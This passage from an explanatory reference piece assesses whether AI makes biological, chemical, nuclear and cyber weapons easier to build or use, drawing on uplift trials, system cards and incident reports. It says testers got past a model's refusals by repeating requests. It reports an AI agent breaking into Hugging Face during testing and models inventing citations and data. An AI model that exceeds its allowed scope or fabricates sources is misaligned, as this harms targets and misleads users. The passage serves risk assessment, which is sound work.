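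That lead could protect people if the strongest models find and close security holes before weaker models can exploit them. It may offer less protection in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had designed. Biology is also a partial exception to the sequence they describe, because specialized models can take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

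Falling training costs alone might take years to bring a capability within an individual's reach. Open-weight models remove most of that wait because the developer pays for the training and then publishes the parameters. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. AISI's testers met few refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did refuse, they got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

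Other measurements give a similar range. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026, using its own index and the newer GLM-5.3. It found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. But public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

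A new closed-model capability might therefore be freely available within about four to ten months, if open developers keep pace. AISI cautions that they may not match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, and that its results don't carry over to other skills. So the lag in benchmark scores is only a rough guide to when an open model could coach somebody through laboratory work. The hardware needed to run the model may not be much of an obstacle for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with leading systems within a year.

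### One release, many chains

If a company releases a model that is better at science, programming and planning in general, the model can immediately improve the chances that any group that has it will succeed with several kinds of weapons. Human expertise is usually narrow. Aum Shinrikyo's work on nerve gas did not teach it to grow anthrax, and a stolen bomb design would not have helped it with either.

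Suppose a group attempts five different weapons, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 2.5 percent. A specialized breakthrough that raises the chance for one weapon to 2 percent brings the total to 3.9 percent. A general model that does the same for all five brings it to 9.6 percent. Real attempts would not be independent or equally difficult, but that does not change the direction of the effect. With a general model, a group that gets stuck on one weapon could also switch to another without recruiting new specialists.

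A general model would still help more with some weapons than with others. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the spread of AI, separates weapons limited mainly by expertise from those limited by physical materials. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and especially cyberattacks are largely in the first group. Someone with flawless advice on building a nuclear bomb would still need plutonium or enriched uranium. In the chain model, the chance of obtaining those materials might be one in a million, and perfect knowledge would not change that.

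The essay also argues that developers can create these abilities without aiming at weapons. A company that trains a model to find software flaws for defenders also trains it to find them for attackers, and medical research overlaps with weapons research in the same way. This makes it hard to remove a general model's dangerous abilities without losing some of its useful ones. A developer that keeps its model closed can at least monitor all the chains at once. After an open release, protection has to come from another part of each chain.

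Defenders can use the same arithmetic, because halving the chance of success at any stage halves it for the whole attack. Sandbrink recommends mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make materials harder to get whether or not the customer had help from AI. But screening would have to be very effective to offset large gains at other stages. In the invented example, it would have to cut the chance of success at the materials stage from 50 percent to about 6 percent to cancel the eightfold rise from 0.005 to 0.04.

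### Has destruction been getting easier for small groups?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 response to Bostrom, he noted that people often warn of this trend with guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg had looked at an index of weapon lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons needed large support teams.

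This is a good objection to the idea that technology in general keeps giving individuals more destructive power. Biological attacks in particular have also been rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites a 2022 estimate that they make up 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks. Anyone who thinks AI will break this pattern needs evidence about AI and can't just extrapolate from the past.

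The lack of a trend is much weaker evidence that the danger is stable, because a chain can become considerably easier before anybody completes it. If each attempt had a 0.005 chance of success, ten attempts would all fail about 95 percent of the time. If that chance rose eightfold, to 0.04, ten attempts would still all fail about 66 percent of the time, so casualty figures would probably not show the increase.

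Sandberg's remark about support teams also suggests why AI might differ from earlier technologies. Powerful weapons have needed many skilled people to build and operate them, and most of those people would refuse to help a mass murderer. If AI agents can do much of that work, the need for a large team will protect the public less than it used to. Researchers can look for this change before an attack happens by testing whether people with AI complete individual stages of the work more often than people without it.

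## Has AI made biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to make?

Researchers and AI companies have tested this, mostly in biology, by measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with only other sources, such as the internet. People with AI do much better at answering questions and writing plans. When novices did laboratory work themselves, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, but that result comes from one large trial with models from mid-2025.

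### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 people were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

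Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial was a harmless type used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The organizers set goals but gave no instructions apart from safety training and a lesson in using AI. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

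Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Statistically, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. It therefore doesn't rule out a doubling in the number of people able to build a virus, which would be alarming.

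Most of the other measurements favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

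Many specialists had expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The outcome surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to an essay that one of the trial's organizers wrote for the research group METR. The essay also notes that experts used to disagree about how often novices succeed without AI. The trial gives a baseline, which would make a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial much easier to interpret.

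Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All had the internet, and some also had OpenAI's o1 model. The group with o1 did somewhat better, but a difference between two such small groups is very weak evidence.

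### Much larger gains at the computer

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks that involved no physical lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments hard problems from eight sets. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and others were programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a statistical range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had taken four of the eight sets without AI, and novices with AI scored higher than they did on three of those four.

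These results should be discounted somewhat. *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those rounded figures is closer to 3.4. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. One long task also came with the published paper describing the method, so it partly tested reading comprehension.

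Even so, the two studies used models from roughly the same period, and one found a gain of three or four times while the other found no clear gain. Physical skill explains some of the difference, because a person can know exactly what to do with a dish of cells and still contaminate it.

A written test also gives people the question, whereas novices in a laboratory have to notice that something has gone wrong, guess which details matter and describe them to the model. About 40 percent of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded a photograph, although one might have helped the model find the problem. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

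Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in computer-based tasks: the models working alone often did better than novices using them. Novices couldn't always tell a good answer from a bad one, or didn't ask for help the model could have given. People may get better at using the models with practice, so a 2025 trial could underestimate how much the same models would eventually help them.

Errors also matter more in laboratory work than in a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice of material can waste several days, and all the necessary steps have to succeed. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, but fewer than 7 percent completed all three core tasks.

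### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

The trial bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge. Skeptics argue that written advice can't replace practice, so most would-be attackers who use a chatbot will still fail in the laboratory. They often cite Aum Shinrikyo's failures.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that this barrier gives a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can put it into words. They then asked three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate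 and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two specialists can recognize correct instructions, but neither author tested whether a novice could ask for them and carry them out. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult chemistry. But growing living cells is different from making an explosive, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

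A more careful version of the argument separates skills by how long they take to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an article from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, estimates that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long protocol takes weeks to months by its estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. The article accepts that this expert judgment is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students acquire every year.

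The Active Site trial supports part of this. Fifty-five percent of novices with only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks, so beginners can clearly learn basic technique. But far fewer finished the whole job, which suggests that basic technique is not enough for it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation for the low success rate. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Before starting it, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right way to join them. This step needed only a computer, so it was where AI ought to have been most useful.

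The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The original count made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle because it recorded 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, but many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

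Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still did not complete the task. If everybody had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 people would have completed it instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and the others might have failed at the bench even with correct advice.

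The reanalysis nevertheless showed that a large part of what had looked like poor manual skill was bad advice from the models, and advice improves as companies release better models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. The evidence now supports Brent and McKelvey's view more than it did when they published it, but it still doesn't establish their claim about finished weapons.

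### What AI adds for trained biologists

It may be more useful to test whether AI helps experts than whether it helps novices. The essay *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts will come first and matters more for the worst outcomes, because experts are already closer to being able to cause them.

Helping experts mainly lets a few capable groups work faster or attempt something worse. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario requires help for novices, so evidence that AI helps one group is weak evidence that it helps the other.

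The best public evidence on experts comes from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about the testing of new models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours of working time to write a full laboratory plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 flaws, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

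| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists who used Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet. The Opus 4.5 group did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, possibly because it could spread its hours over four days instead of three. The model did about as well by itself as with a biologist, so the biologists seem to have added little to the written plan.

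No plan was complete, and the best had two critical failures. A simplified calculation treats each of the 18 possible failures as equally likely and independent of the others. An average of 6.6 failures then implies a 0.03 percent chance of a plan with none, and an average of 4.3 implies about 0.7 percent, which is more than 25 times as high but still tiny. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8, which on the same assumption would give a 15 percent chance. Correcting a few more errors could therefore raise the chance of a complete plan much more than the gradual fall in the average suggests.

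Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders judged that no plan was both likely to work and heavily dependent on the model's help. The model tended to elaborate on bad ideas without challenging them. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen experts tested the model, and the median expert rated it a useful time-saver, but below the level of a knowledgeable specialist. Several concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may simply be worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

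Two months later, Anthropic published stronger results for its successor, Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with a partner skilled at using language models. Their task was to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

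Six teams are too few to show that generalists with AI are better than specialists with AI. If all the teams were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places by luck one time in five. But specialists should normally win such a contest easily, so the result does suggest that the model supplied much of the specialist knowledge. The estimate of time saved is less certain, because it compares a real exercise with the graders' guesses, and nobody grew a plant to check the plans.

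Five teams of three people also used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring and producing the agent, which require physical work as well as advice. Expert reviewers found a critical gap in every plan. They also found that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, invented citations and data, and occasionally made errors that would have ruined the project if nobody had caught them.

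As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with only basic technical training with known chemical and biological weapons. This does not mean that such a person has succeeded. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the equivalent level for new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. But in a summary reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

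Later models have brought smaller changes. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, most experts who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it could help with most steps but left narrow gaps. A few considered it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and none compared it to a world-leading expert. Its scores on biology tests mostly rose by a few points. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* places the version released in August 2026 at the company's "High" level of capability for biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra stayed at that level, which, according to Notebookcheck, means it can't yet create a new deadly virus or chemical threat entirely by itself.

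AI companies ran or commissioned most of these expert trials on their own products, with small groups, and judged the results on paper. A trial comparing trained biologists' work in the lab with and without AI would be far more informative, but none seems to have been published. According to METR's essay, this is partly because experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

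There is even less evidence from actual use. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that the company considered risky (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users were not amateurs, which fits the argument that experts are the first concern. But risky research is common in legitimate biology, so we can't tell from these cases how many people want AI's help with a weapon.

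### Agents that run biological design tools

So far AI has advised a person who does the work. An AI agent could also operate the specialized design tools that Sandbrink worried about, which normally need an expert user. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested for RAND whether seven leading models could do this.

Many of the models scored around 80 percent when a question asked which tool could do a given job, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what the project needed. The researchers also had the models run two tools on simple exercises. The models could operate both, but most could not do so every time, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information did not reliably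 help. Closed models also refused many requests, particularly those involving viruses.

Agents therefore remove some of the need for expertise, but they are unreliable, so someone has to spot their bad results. An expert can do this, so an agent that works half the time may still save them weeks, but a novice may not be able to.

Other tests from late 2026 found similar results for agents that plan laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) sets complete planning problems in DNA assembly, the task on which many of Active Site's novices received bad advice. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall. It passed 27 percent of the tasks that required a full protocol, and 14 of 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts at each. When it failed, it tended to make a single fatal mistake in a nearly correct plan, of a kind that an experienced biologist would routinely check for.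 It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge.

This qualifies the SecureBio reanalysis, because newer models may avoid the particular errors that misled novices in 2025 and still make other errors in a complete plan. Taking ten attempts helps only if the user can tell which one is right. That judgment is still the scarce skill, although a model might learn it by checking its own work.

AI has done much better at some design work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude models tried to design proteins that attach to 15 targets, the way many drugs do, and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project today. A specialist might have needed weeks or months for each target. In another test, Mythos 5 matched leading human specialists at designing RNA sequences. But a protein that attaches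 to one target is much simpler than a virus, which has to survive, reproduce and spread.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is less evidence on chemical weapons, and no published laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's. Specialists who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, somewhat higher than the median rating in biology. Anthropic also reports that people with doctorates but no relevant expertise did significantly better with the model than a control group did with the internet, and produced plans that were plausible on paper.

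The obstacles came after the planning. The model made arithmetic mistakes that had to be caught by hand, and it presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. Its instructions for larger-scale production were so general that only a trained chemist could follow them, and it couldn't solve the physical problems of a large-scale attack. If Danzig is right that chemists can rely more on recipes, good advice may help more in chemistry. But chemicals don't spread from person to person like a contagious virus, so an attacker needs more of them to harm more people. Lowering the skill needed for chemical weapons could lead to more attacks like the one on the Tokyo subway, but these would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

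The main barrier to making nuclear weapons is still obtaining fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which advice can't supply. AI could help engineers in a national program design equipment or solve production problems, which might shorten the program. It would do very little for a small group with no fissile material, unless it helped them steal some. The Mythos system cards have long chapters on chemistry and biology but contain no comparable trial for nuclear weapons.

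### How far has the threshold fallen?

The evidence that AI makes these weapons easier to make is strongest for planning. That AI reduces the time and skill needed for planning is well established in biology and fairly well supported in chemistry. The reduction is largest for people who already have some training, who are also the most able to notice the model's mistakes. For the physical work, the evidence is consistent with anything from no help to slightly more than doubling novices' success, and that range is for models more than a year old.

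These gains fall far short of Bostrom's "easy nukes". Nobody in any of these trials produced a complete and workable plan for a mass-casualty weapon, even with unfiltered models and doctorates in biology. But none of the trials rules out his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, which needs only five semi-skilled people working for a year. Such a team would have months to correct its errors, so sixteen hours at a computer is a poor test of what it could do with AI.

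Access will also change faster than researchers can run such trials. On general tests, open-weight models lag the leading models by four to ten months. If the same lag holds for biology, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August 2026 and February 2027, and its users could remove its safeguards.

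## In cyberattacks, is AI an assistant or the weapon?

An attacker does most of the work of hacking by giving commands to computers, and an AI agent can give those commands too. Hacking doesn't require the hands-on laboratory work that most novices failed at in the Active Site trial. Whether AI is an assistant or the weapon in a cyberattack depends on how much of the work the attacker hands over to it.

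### From advice to a whole operation

At the low end of the scale, a person asks a chatbot how a kind of attack works, or has it write an email to fool a victim. At the next level, the model writes or improves the attacker's software, but the person decides when and where to use it. Higher still, an agent works inside the victim's network, choosing which computer to try next and gathering data, while a person approves the main decisions. At the top, the person sets a goal and the agent carries out the attack on its own.

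Most of the attackers Anthropic has caught used AI near the bottom of this scale. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine percent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5 percent had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered.

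The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, as more people of low or moderate skill used Claude during live operations. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score.

The highest score went to a group of spies whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 hacking techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It was dangerous because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. Guru and colleagues write that the group used Claude "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator". According to the forensics company Paraben, which summarized Anthropic's original paper, the Chinese state sponsored the group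 and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

Published reports from other organizations show a similar shift. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list, records 289 attacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack by itself in 25.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself | Share |
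|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and journalists and security firms are more likely to write up an attack if AI ran it. Only 57 of the 289 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but reporting bias alone probably can't explain a rise from nothing to almost half in two years.

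### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software first, and offered up to $100 million worth of use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access", meaning that defenders get a capability before attackers do.

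The size of the advance depends on which skill is measured. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then develop an "exploit", a way of using the weakness to make the program do something its owner doesn't want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

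The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The volunteers who maintain curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The browser maker Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

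A jump in AI's ability to develop exploits would probably be worse than a jump in its ability to find flaws. Attackers don't need to discover anything new if they can quickly exploit public flaws that many organizations have been slow to fix. Exploit development also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from checking it by hand.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could combine these skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview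 succeeded 73 percent of the time.

In that first evaluation, the model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves computers that control industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, the institute later found that the version Anthropic gave its partners finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No other model had finished it.

These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies without human help, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

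### Attacks that agents have run

Real attacks have since provided some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during security testing by OpenAI. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face described the intrusion as "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and found no sign that the agent had tampered with its public models.

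In November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. The attackers wrote in Russian, and their targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attackers' system watches for security updates to widely used software, infers which flaw each update fixes, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. People still had to build the system and connect it to AI models. Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition, since Hugging Face described a July break-in in much the same words, although that one came out of a test and was not meant to do harm.

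Other campaigns relied more on people, or at least nobody has shown that they ran independently. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a criminal's team of agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign that used 44 agents against targets in Japan. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a lone attacker who took 72 hours to complete a break-in that would normally take weeks.

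Some AI-run attacks fail. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, describes an attacker whose autonomous attempts could not get past login checks, but who then succeeded with conventional methods. The security company Vectra AI compared five attacks and found that the two in which nobody directed the individual steps were the slowest, at four days or more. Five cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that a skilled person with agents is still more effective than agents alone. Even a slow agent can do a lot of damage, because an attacker can run many copies at once without supervising them.

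Agents are also easy to notice. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked several campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found that the agents used standard hacking tools and left distinctive traces. Google's analysts likewise found that the Russian-speaking group's system gave up stealth for speed. This is a bigger problem for spies than for vandals who want to destroy a network in an hour and may not care if they are detected afterwards.

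### Ability without skill

The direct-weapon reading also holds only if many people can use the weapon. In 2026 the national security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about AI models that can break into networks on their own. They wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Their practical advice was mostly standard, and they acknowledged that it was not new.

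The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the important change is in who can attack. His *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes seven hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but they did have rare skills. Later, "script kiddies" attacked computers with tools they had not written and did not understand. AI widens the gap between what people can do and what they know how to do.

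Schneier calls current models "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things", which fits the view that AI makes other weapons easier to use. His concern resembles Amodei's point about ability and motive. Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare because their years of training also teach a code of ethics. People who get the ability from AI skip that training, including the ethics. But Schneier also writes that models can steal data and destroy systems with little direction, which goes beyond giving advice.

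He doubts that safeguards will hold for long, because people will share open models that have none. He goes too far in calling these models just as good as the leading ones. They trail by several months at hacking, though that lag gives defenders only a little time. The Russian-speaking group already ran some models on its own machines, and Otto reports that attackers have used free, open-source hacking frameworks against an American aerospace organization and organizations in Asia.

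Some direct evidence shows that AI helps unskilled attackers. teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking* describes a relatively low-skilled attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to scout targets, analyze stolen data and write code. Google has warned that AI gives poorly funded attackers the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). An unskilled attacker with agents can try a great many targets, but nothing published so far shows such an attacker defeating a target with a serious security team.

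### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cyber theft in history. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). In the company's own account, AI played a much smaller part in the theft.

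*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) follows that account. In June, an engineer on the team that manages the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the hackers had already learned what his job was and whom he worked with. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a company that did not exist and interviewed him over several rounds, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. Then they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

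The hackers used AI only after that, on October 20, when they took over the systems of two wallet developers using the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies it.

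Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the hack was that the victim had AI. The hackers used a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he says that "none of it required a model."

Segal is right about what the attack required, but nobody outside the group knows whether the hackers had AI write the recruiter's messages or the malicious software. The same group had succeeded before without any known help from AI. Communications of the ACM reports that the FBI also held it responsible for the $1.46 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, where the attackers altered a web page and staff approved a transfer without checking its details.

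By the bottleneck test from earlier in this reference, this case is clearly not evidence that AI is a weapon anyone can use. The hackers had an AI tool within reach, but they still needed five months, an invented company and people who could carry off an interview. The tool served them roughly as a careless employee with too much access would have. This is a new weakness for any company that gives such tools wide permissions, and it will become more common as more companies do so.

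### How far is this from devastation?

Binance survived, and by November 3 it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money. It promised to cover its customers' losses. It said it had replenished 98 percent of the affected assets within two days of the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Theft also transfers money without destroying factories or crops, so the $6.3 billion stolen overstates the loss to the world.

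NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, is a better guide to how destructive a cyberattack can be. It wiped computers at companies in many countries, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion. That is far below Bostrom's economic threshold, which, with world GDP at roughly $120 trillion, means losing more than $60 trillion every year for over a decade.

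| Event | Loss | Share of one year's world GDP |
|---|---|---|
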